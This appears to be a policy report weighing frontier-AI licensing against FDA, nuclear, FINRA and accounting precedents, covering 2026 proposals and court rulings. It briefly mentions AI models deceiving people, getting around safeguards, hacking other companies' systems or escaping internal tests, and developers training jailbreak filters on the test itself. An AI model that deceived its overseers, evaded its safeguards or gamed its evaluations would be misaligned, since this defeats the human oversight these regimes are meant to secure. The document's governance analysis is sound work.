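A company first tests a drug on animals, then tells the FDA how it plans to test it on people. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trial. In phase 1, usually 20 to 100 volunteers take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives the first real evidence on whether the drug works. Phase 3 typically compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. By the FDA's estimates, about 70% of drugs get through phase 1, a third of those get through phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those get through phase 3, so about 6% pass all three.

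The company then submits its results, and FDA scientists often redo the analysis from the raw data. A standard review takes about ten months from the date the agency accepts the application.

Monitoring continues after approval, because a trial of 3,000 people can easily miss a side effect that harms one in 10,000. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Almost a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public safety notice.

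### The same steps for a frontier model

In a 2024 study, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, asked what AI policy could learn from the FDA. The study traces the agency's power to its control over market approval, because a company cannot make money from a drug it is not allowed to sell. AI has no general equivalent. The closest is a federal certification that covers only cloud services holding government data.

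If Congress created such a gate, a model might pass through stages like these.

| Stage | Drug | Possible equivalent for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to begin | FDA can stop the first human trial | Regulator can stop a training run or the first internal use |
| Early trials | Up to 100 volunteers | Tests for dangerous abilities on isolated computers |
| Larger trials | Hundreds, then thousands of patients | Use by vetted testers, then by trusted organisations |
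| Approval | Sale for a stated condition | Release with stated safeguards |
| Monitoring | Side-effect reports, new warnings, withdrawal | Incident reports, stronger safeguards, suspension |

Anthropic did something like the third stage voluntarily when it gave Mythos 5 only to a few trusted organisations.

AI Now also describes FDA powers that an AI regulator could copy. The FDA can ban from the industry a researcher who falsifies trial records, and a similar rule might deter an executive from hiding a bad test result. The FDA can also have suspect drugs stopped at the border, but that power would be much harder to copy because anyone can download a foreign model's weights without going through customs.

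Deciding who needs a licence is difficult too. AI Now points out that if developing AI for internal use counts as entering the market, even Walmart becomes an AI company. If only sales count, the rule misses models that developers use only internally. A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would at least exclude most companies like Walmart.

### Where the comparison breaks

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, which determines what the trials have to measure. A frontier model has no such defined use. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and do so in about one in five prescriptions for common drugs in the United States. But a trained doctor makes that choice, while most users of a model decide for themselves how to use it. A regulator could instead license a particular way of offering the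 model, such as through the company's website with certain safeguards, and require a new licence before the company released the weights.

The FDA can also weigh a drug's benefits against its risks to the same patients. Someone with terminal cancer may accept severe side effects. With a frontier model, the benefits and the worst risks often fall on different people.

A bigger obstacle is the lack of a settled test of whether a model is safe. Drug researchers can count heart attacks in two groups of patients. A comment on an annotated copy of OpenAI's June plan, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, says that methods for measuring recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and a system of certified assessors, do not yet exist and will probably take years to build. If a developer had to prove its model safe before then, the regulator would have to refuse every application,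 even for safe models, or accept weak evidence.

Frequent updates make the timing problem worse, because a standard drug review takes ten months, longer than the usual gap between major models. A regulator would also have to decide which changes need approval. In June Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier to block Amazon's jailbreak, and a rule requiring approval for every change would have delayed that repair. Drug law lets manufacturers make minor production changes and report them later, but a small change to a model's training can have unexpected effects.

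Finally, unlike an unapproved drug in a warehouse, an unreleased model can do harm, for example by breaking into another company's computers. Nuclear regulation fits this risk better, because for decades a utility needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. An AI regulator could similarly require a permit before a large training run. At that point it could inspect the company's security and its plans for containing the model, but it could not test abilities the model did not yet have.

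### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging private companies to build reactors and making sure those reactors were safe. The conflict affected what the public learned. In 1965, scientists working for the commission estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, but the commission did not release their findings until 1973. At hearings in 1972, some of its experts said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work and that managers had discouraged them from raising the problem.

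In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, moving its regulatory staff to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its research and promotional work to another agency. The NRC therefore opened in January 1975 with experienced inspectors, which a new AI regulator would lack. Kelly's *Paths to an AI Agency* finds from a set of case studies that American agencies usually begin with existing units, often after a crisis.

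The split is a reason not to give AI oversight to the Commerce Department, as the FRONTIER Act would. The department runs a programme to sell American AI abroad, so an official who delayed a leading model could damage the department's own results. It also has little experience of regulating AI safety. Its testing centre, CAISI, belongs to a standards agency. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* notes that this agency is not a regulator (Baird (2026)). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has complained that CAISI lacks a permanent director. Citing press reports, he has also complained that it has stopped publishing some findings about Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026)).

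Giving the work to a different agency would not necessarily separate regulation from promotion. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and fine companies at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part. The department has nuclear-weapons scientists and some of the world's fastest computers, but it also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power, and it works with AI companies on scientific research.

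Separating safety regulation from promotion of the industry also has a drawback, because the public blames a safety regulator for accidents but seldom for useful projects that never get built. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

### Did regulators stop nuclear construction?

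Critics of the NRC say it stifled reactor construction. They often point out that no plant went through the commission's whole process, from first application to operation, until Vogtle 3 in Georgia in 2023. NuScale, which develops small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work getting its first design approved.

However, the slump began before the NRC opened. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, and they eventually cancelled every order placed after 1973. The oil crisis had sharply slowed the growth in electricity demand, and rising interest rates made large projects harder to finance. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) also found that construction costs roughly tripled between American reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972. Changing safety rules contributed to that increase, so the timing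 is a better defence of the NRC than of nuclear regulation in general.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) examined why American nuclear plants became more expensive. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some soft costs probably also came from regulation, since inspections and redesigns leave workers waiting, so the study does not fully separate the effect of regulation from other causes.

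Recent projects suggest more clearly that construction is the main source of delays and high costs. The NRC took about four years to license Vogtle's two new reactors, and the owners then took more than eleven years to finish them. The project finished seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. A similar pair in South Carolina got its licence in the same year, but the owners abandoned it in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. South Korea also licenses its reactors, yet Lovering and colleagues found that its costs fell over several decades, partly because it built similar designs repeatedly.

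The benefits of nuclear licensing are harder to measure. No member of the American public is known to have died from radiation after an accident at a commercial reactor, but nobody can say how many accidents licensing prevented. Leaving reactors unbuilt can also cause deaths if coal plants run instead. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution.

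### What drug licensing costs and saves

Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen (2016) estimated that a new drug costs about $2.6 billion to develop, including spending on failed drugs and the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten (2020) estimated a median of $985 million from public data on a different group of drugs. Regulation accounts for only part of either figure, because companies would run some trials even if regulators didn't require them.

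Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But some of the missing drugs would probably have been useless. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that had reached the market before companies had to prove effectiveness, it found 1,051 ineffective.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved and later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. AI Now worries that the fees also give the industry leverage, because companies negotiate with the agency every five years over how the money will be used. It cites an estimate that fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work, which is about right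 for human medicines, but the share for the whole agency is less than half.

The best standard of proof for a drug depends on the disease it treats. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that the usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a useless drug should rise to about 25% for pancreatic cancer, because patients have so few alternatives. They would be stricter than the FDA for some less deadly conditions. An AI regulator could likewise ask for less evidence about a model that is only slightly more capable than those already on sale.

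Nobody has comparable figures for AI. Delaying the release of a model that is good at hacking would keep it from criminals, but also from the people repairing hospital software. Which effect matters more would depend partly on how soon criminals could get a similar model elsewhere. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and chemicals, and predicts that compulsory government standards would protect models best and cost the industry most. These are informed judgements about security against theft and misuse, not about whether a licence would make a model's release safer.

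### The 2023 proposal

The AI licensing debate took shape in 2023. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worked out the reasoning in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper's many contributors included researchers at universities and policy institutes, and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

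"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) gave three reasons why frontier models need special rules. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly. The last is probably the best argument for licensing. The FDA can have a drug removed from pharmacies, but no agency can recall model weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, so only checks before release can work.

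Anderljung and colleagues proposed three "building blocks": a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators know what companies are developing, and a way to enforce the standards. Licensing was one option for enforcement, and would cover release and possibly development. The other main option was a supervisor that could identify and punish violations. They warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly, and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was not precise enough for a law. California and the EU have since adopted versions of reporting and enforcement without requiring developers to get a licence.

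Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom the paper thanks for feedback, replied that restricting access to powerful models would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to use them. Licensing could also protect large developers from competition, because a start-up may not survive years of paperwork like NuScale's, which a company with billions in revenue can afford.

In 2024 a Senate bill proposed an AI Safety Review Office that could have kept risky models off the market. The bill did not become law, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

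### The proposals of 2026

The Institute for Law & AI reports that senior Trump administration officials had considered a compulsory licensing system like the FDA's before the June order against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that Trump now controls releases through "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", without explicit authority from Congress.

Khanna (2026) published a five-point plan on 10 September. He wants a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes", and criminal penalties for releasing a model the agency has not certified. Before certification, a developer would have to show that it could contain the model, with a kill switch and a rule against the model rewriting itself without human permission. The plan also includes compulsory insurance, liability for AI agents on the open internet, and protection for whistleblowers. Containment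 is easier to test than safety in general. But the criminal penalties, as Khanna described them, apply to release, so they might not cover a model that escapes from an internal test.

Later that month, Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary.

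Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar would go further. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announces a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment once the pause ended, and that the bill faces long odds in a Republican Congress.

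The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is a serious weakness. It includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models write software, prove difficult theorems and answer expert questions in many fields, so a court could reasonably decide that the permanent ban already covers them. The new agency would then have little left to license.

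John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, has been less specific. On 14 September he said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later he called the threats real and said Trump was "not really dug in" against rules (Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). By then, Senate negotiators were discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, and their draft would also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

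Under licensing, a model stays off the market until officials approve it. If officials only have a power to block, the company can release the model unless they act in time. An understaffed office would then let dangerous models through, whereas under licensing it would hold safe ones back.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from political pressure by putting several commissioners in charge and limiting the president's power to fire them. The FTC, for example, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By law, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

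In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the limit on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives executive power to the president, and the majority reasoned that he must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases and sues in federal court, all of which the Court considers executive. The Court overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had protected the commissioners.

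Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concludes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the ruling directly covers only the FTC, but that similar removal protections at dozens of agencies now appear legally weak. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its distinct history. An AI licensing agency would have no comparable history, and refusing licences and punishing companies would almost certainly count as executive power.

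The ruling weakens the nuclear model more than the drug model. NRC commissioners have the same kind of protection from dismissal that FTC commissioners had, and Trump had already dismissed one NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. The president has always been able to dismiss the FDA's commissioner at will, and would have had the same power over the head of Sanders's cabinet-level agency even under the old law. Congress has mainly lost the option of creating an independent AI commission with the power to grant licences.

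### Should the president decide?

The majority in *Slaughter* sees presidential control as a democratic safeguard, because if officials use their power badly, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". The Court adds that agencies insulated from the president are not free of politics, because they often become more dependent on Congress. The accountability argument is particularly strong for frontier AI, because deciding how much risk of a catastrophe the country should accept is partly a moral choice, and it is hard to see why unelected specialists should make it alone. These specialists may also have worked for the companies they regulate, or hope to work for them.

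But elections are a weak check on individual licences. Voters choose a president on many issues at once, and much of the evidence about a dangerous model may be secret. A second-term president cannot run again, so voters can punish only his party. A president could also favour a friendly company or delay one he disliked. The June order against Anthropic raised suspicions of such bias, and under a licensing law they could arise at every major release. Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Gadinis reports.

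The three dissenting justices, led by Sonia Sotomayor, said the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice. They also asked why the Constitution should allow independence only for agencies that influence monetary policy.

The FDA's experience suggests that published standards can restrain a president even when he can dismiss the head of the agency. In October 2020 the agency told makers of Covid-19 vaccines to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months, which made approval before the presidential election very unlikely. Trump called this a "political hit job", but the agency kept the standard, and the first authorisation came in December. Courts can also limit political interference. In 2011 President Obama's health secretary overruled the FDA's plan to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge found in 2013 that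 the decision was politically motivated and reversed it. The judge could compare the decision with the agency's scientific findings, which would not be possible if an AI regulator kept its tests secret.

Congress can still require Senate confirmation for an agency's leaders, a minimum number of members for a decision, or votes from both parties. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make an agency slow or unable to act. A deadlocked licensing agency would keep every new model off the market.

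*Slaughter* also leaves room for independent bodies that use no executive power. Congress could probably create one to investigate frontier models and report its findings, with members the president could not dismiss at will. That body could announce that a model had failed its tests, but only an official who answers to the president could refuse the licence.

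## An industry-funded standards body, on the model of FINRA and accounting

After *Slaughter*, a new licensing agency would answer to the president, and it would probably have to pay its testers government salaries. Several AI companies and some of Trump's officials prefer a private body funded by developers and supervised by a government agency. Lawyers call this a self-regulatory organisation (SRO). The usual American model is FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers.

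### How brokers regulate themselves

Congress laid the legal basis for FINRA in 1938, four years after it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under federal law, almost every firm that trades shares for the public must join FINRA to do business. FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 individual brokers, and their fees pay its costs.

FINRA's staff draft its rules, but a major rule takes effect only after the SEC has asked for public comment and approved it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that FINRA's board has 10 industry governors and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with the industry.

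Suppose a broker persuades a retired client to trade every week because he earns a commission on each trade. A FINRA examiner might spot the pattern in the firm's records, or the client might complain. FINRA can fine the broker, suspend him or ban him from the industry, and it can expel a firm. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. The law does not let an expelled firm keep serving the public outside FINRA.

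Congress has used the same design for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

### FINRA's record

Critics mostly accuse FINRA of being too lenient with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA's largest penalty is some evidence for his claim. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, about 3% of its revenue that year, for misleading customers and for outages that locked them out of their accounts.

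FINRA can also label a firm "restricted" if its record is unusually bad. According to Kahn, SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that seemed to qualify in the first year, but FINRA labelled none. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it is not neutral.

Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied the records of American financial advisers and found that about 7% had a history of misconduct. Around half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA publishes these records, and no AI developer does the same for its own staff, but publication did not keep many offenders out of the industry.

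The worst case of capture involved FINRA's predecessor, which also owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. Two years later the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police its members. The predecessor had to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and give outsiders at least half of its board seats.

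A government regulator does not always do better than an industry-funded one. FINRA's own review found that it had received warnings about Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, when he was running a fraud that grew to about $7 billion. The SEC's office in Texas had suspected him since 1997, but both regulators acted far too late.

### Thirty days with the model

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because good testers and large-scale tests are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

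The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and a model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. Its developer would share it with the body for up to 30 days before release. The body would test the model's skill at hacking and knowledge of biological threats, and look for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. National laboratories would help with tests that touch on national security. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter, and wants the body eventually to write secret ones so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

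Review would be voluntary at first, much like the arrangement in Trump's June order. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever its country of origin. Hassabis does not say when review would become mandatory or who would decide that the tests were good enough. Kahn reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary review but wanted independent audits and "a clear and precise roadmap" for making review compulsory.

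The electricity grid is a discouraging precedent for voluntary standards. American power companies set up a voluntary reliability body in 1968. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had violated several of the voluntary standards. Congress responded by making such standards compulsory in 2005, and regulators began enforcing them in 2007, almost 40 years after the companies set up the voluntary body.

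Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) presents this as one of the body's main powers. A coordinated slowdown could solve the problem that made Anthropic drop its promise to pause, because no company would have to slow down alone. But competitors who agree to delay their products normally risk breaking antitrust law, and the Nasdaq dealers' conduct is a good reason to have that law. Developers would need an exemption, preferably one requiring a government official to approve each slowdown.

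The plan is weakest on internal use. A developer would hand over its model shortly before release, when its staff might already have used it for weeks. It would never hand over a model it did not plan to release, such as the main attacker in the Hugging Face incident. Thomas would go further and require models to pass safety tests before a developer used them internally.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed AI regulation, thought it better than direct government control. The companies' broad approval might mean that the plan is sensible, or that they expect it to place few demands on them. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst whom Kahn quotes, takes the second view and calls the plan a "self-serving roadmap".

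### Who would supervise it?

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints the story, says the new regulator would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources hoped it would satisfy both Wall Street, which feared cyberattacks, and AI companies, which disliked improvised measures such as the June order against Anthropic. The sources did not make clear who would pay for the body or what it would test.

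The plan seems to have changed by September. Earlier reports had pointed to the SEC, but Gadinis wrote on 17 September that the Treasury wanted the body to report to a Treasury official. Neither version appears in a published bill or order, so the evidence for the change is limited to these reports.

Meanwhile, the administration took a different route, and in early August the leading developers agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials did not plan to publish the framework, or even to say which models it covers. Without that information, a small developer could not know whether it was close to being covered.

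On 25 September Trump said he would not make Bessent his AI chief and planned instead to appoint an adviser and create an "AI force" (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). Four days later he signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI, and technology executives signed a separate accord the same day (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Unlike FINRA, which brokers have to join, the accord is voluntary.

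Thomas doubts that the SEC would be a good supervisor. It knows more about SROs than any other agency, but it has no experts in cyberattacks or biological weapons and no secure facilities for testing them. Congress chose other agencies to oversee such bodies for the grid (the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission) and horse racing (the FTC), which appears to contradict Kahn's claim that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to do so. The SEC's existing authority covers securities firms, so it would need a new statute to make an AI developer join an SRO.

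Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI's testing staff and keep it inside the Commerce Department, but separate from the standards agency that now houses CAISI. This plan has problems, because Commerce promotes the AI industry and CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. Thomas accepts Commerce's role as a promoter because he thinks every agency will now follow the party in power anyway. Independence would come from the SRO's board, whose members the president could not dismiss.

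That protection might be weaker than it looks. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the members of a nominally private audit regulator as federal officers, partly because the SEC appoints them. Thomas would limit the supervisor to vetoing candidates, which should help, but he also suggests that the statute might name the first independent directors. His rule for choosing later ones would also let developers block anyone they considered too hostile, because each candidate would need majority support from the industry directors as well as from the independent ones.

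### When the company pays for its own grade

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and policy specialists Tabassi and Duffy think the choice of FINRA as a model matters less than the details. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they identify five unsolved problems: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. On independence, they draw the closest comparison with credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the grade and can switch to another agency.

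Before the 2008 crisis, credit rating agencies gave their top grade to huge numbers of bonds backed by risky mortgages. An official inquiry found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Faulty models of the housing market explain part of this, so an older episode is better evidence of how payment affects ratings. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged borrowers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

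Graham Steele, a senior Treasury official under President Biden, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) that an SRO can be one piece of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries that Congress could lock in a system that suits a few established companies and their investors. FINRA's history fits his argument. It has operated for decades under an agency with its own investigators, and that agency had to step in during the Nasdaq affair.

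Industry funding need not corrupt auditors if companies cannot choose who gets the money. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested this with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required pollution audits and factories ordinarily hired and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

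An AI body could copy all three changes. Thomas would fund it through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million for every $100 billion of spending, enough to hire 100 engineers at $1 million a year, which he thinks is what good ones cost. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* argues for such funding over annual votes in Congress. Developers could not cancel their contributions to punish the body for a harsh report, and Congress could not easily cut its funding.

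### Secrets, allies and unreliable tests

AI testers might discover national-security secrets, such as a model's ability to break into a power station. FINRA's examiners have never made such a discovery. The standards body's early access to every leading model would also make it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Nguyen and colleagues want the body and the intelligence agencies to agree in advance on three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings shared only with the developer, and classified details. They fear that without such limits the agencies would classify more and more. A small group with security clearances would pass on information about threats, but the agencies would not write the tests.

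Foreign governments have little reason to accept the judgments of an American body that American companies pay for. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and set aside money for studying effects on privacy and other rights. Including allies seems worthwhile, especially since Britain's AI Security Institute already has testers. Widening the body's remit is riskier, because a board that must consider privacy and inequality as well as biological weapons may handle none of them well.

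Access currently depends on what each company agrees to show for each release. Nguyen and colleagues propose a multiyear agreement that covers both funding and access, including access to internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They also want evaluation to become a profession, with scholarships, stable careers and limits on how easily evaluators can move to the companies they review. Thomas adds that the body could license the safety staff who approve a developer's tests. The risk of losing that licence would give employees a personal reason to refuse a bad approval, and they could take the licence to another employer after refusing.

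Nobody yet has a reliable way to measure how dangerous a frontier model is, and a certificate for one version may mean little after the next update. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, and acknowledge that early results are provisional. This is probably right for now, but a certified process can still produce a dangerous product, as PIP's breast implants showed.

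Their main remedy is to separate three jobs that Hassabis would give to one body.

| Job | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Defining "safe" and "tested" | A neutral standards group | Nobody in the AI industry |
| Building shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks | Mainly AI companies |
| Testing the models | Public-interest institutions such as RAND, working with other evaluators | Multiyear agreements that also guarantee access |

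The separation would stop a developer from influencing the pass mark by paying for the test, but it would be hard to finance. Congress can withdraw public money, and some of the biggest donors to AI safety work, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. Nguyen and colleagues do not say where enough neutral money would come from. Their design also leaves nobody clearly in charge of acting on a bad result, since the testers could not stop a release.

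### How accountants separated the standard from the audit

Gadinis prefers accounting to FINRA as a model because accounting separates the people who write the rules from those who check compliance. He thinks AI companies have built much of what they need, including safety frameworks and outside tests. METR, for instance, spent a month in spring 2026 with unreleased models at four companies. In his view, AI companies still lack a common written standard and independent auditors to verify that each company has met it.

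International accounting standards began in 1973 with a committee of the accounting profession's organisations. Gadinis describes it as a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed, and in 2001 a new board replaced it. The new board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and took their salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 securities regulators, including the SEC and the European Commission, formed a monitoring board that could veto appointments but had no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the international standards. The United States has its own, similarly designed standards board, the FASB.

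For AI, such a board might write a rule for models above a certain level of hacking ability. Before any internal use of such a model, the developer would have to test it on a specified set of targets with its safeguards removed, isolate the computers it runs on, and have outsiders try to break the isolation. An auditor from a separate firm would then check the records, repeat some of the tests and publish an opinion. The developer could not rewrite this rule when a deadline approached, although it can rewrite its own safety framework.

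Gadinis somewhat overstates the change when he describes the new board as "severed from the industry that paid for it". For years after 2001, the largest accounting firms gave the foundation a substantial part of its budget, although they could not choose individual board members. In February 2001 the foundation's chairman, Paul Volcker, also asked the energy company Enron for $500,000 over five years. Enron's auditor recorded that a company executive wanted to know whether the gift would bring "any formal or informal access" to the process.

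Governments can also pressure an independent board into changing its rules. During the banking panic of October 2008, European governments threatened to override the international accounting board's rule on valuing banks' assets. The board changed the rule within days, without its usual consultation, so that banks could avoid reporting some losses. The FASB relaxed its valuation rules the next spring after members of Congress threatened to legislate. A government that feared losing an AI race with China could put the same pressure on a board that sets safety standards.

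### Enron had an auditor

Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inventing profits. It had an independent accounting standard to follow, and Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, was responsible for checking its compliance.

Part of the problem was the accounting standard itself. Enron moved debts into separate entities, which the rules then let it leave out of its accounts if outside investors supplied at least 3% of the capital. Enron designed its entities around that threshold, and some failed to meet even that. A precise threshold for an AI model would invite the same behaviour. For example, a developer told to keep jailbreaks below 1% on a standard test could train its filter on that test.

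Enron's auditor, Andersen, failed as well. It earned $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company. Carl Bass, a specialist at Andersen, objected to several of Enron's accounting methods. Enron complained, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from its Enron work.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Auditors may no longer sell most consulting services to the companies they audit, independent directors must hire the auditors, and a new oversight board inspects audits and can ban auditors. Fees from listed companies now fund the FASB. These changes helped less than one might hope. The board's inspectors found that 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, though this fell to 39% in 2024. These figures exaggerate how common the problem is, because the inspectors pick many of the riskier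 audits.

Good standards are not enough if auditors check compliance carelessly, as Germany's Wirecard affair shows. The payments company, which reported under international accounting standards, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade, and for several years had relied on documents from a third party instead of asking the bank directly. Someone auditing an AI developer would make a similar mistake by accepting the developer's own summary of its test logs.

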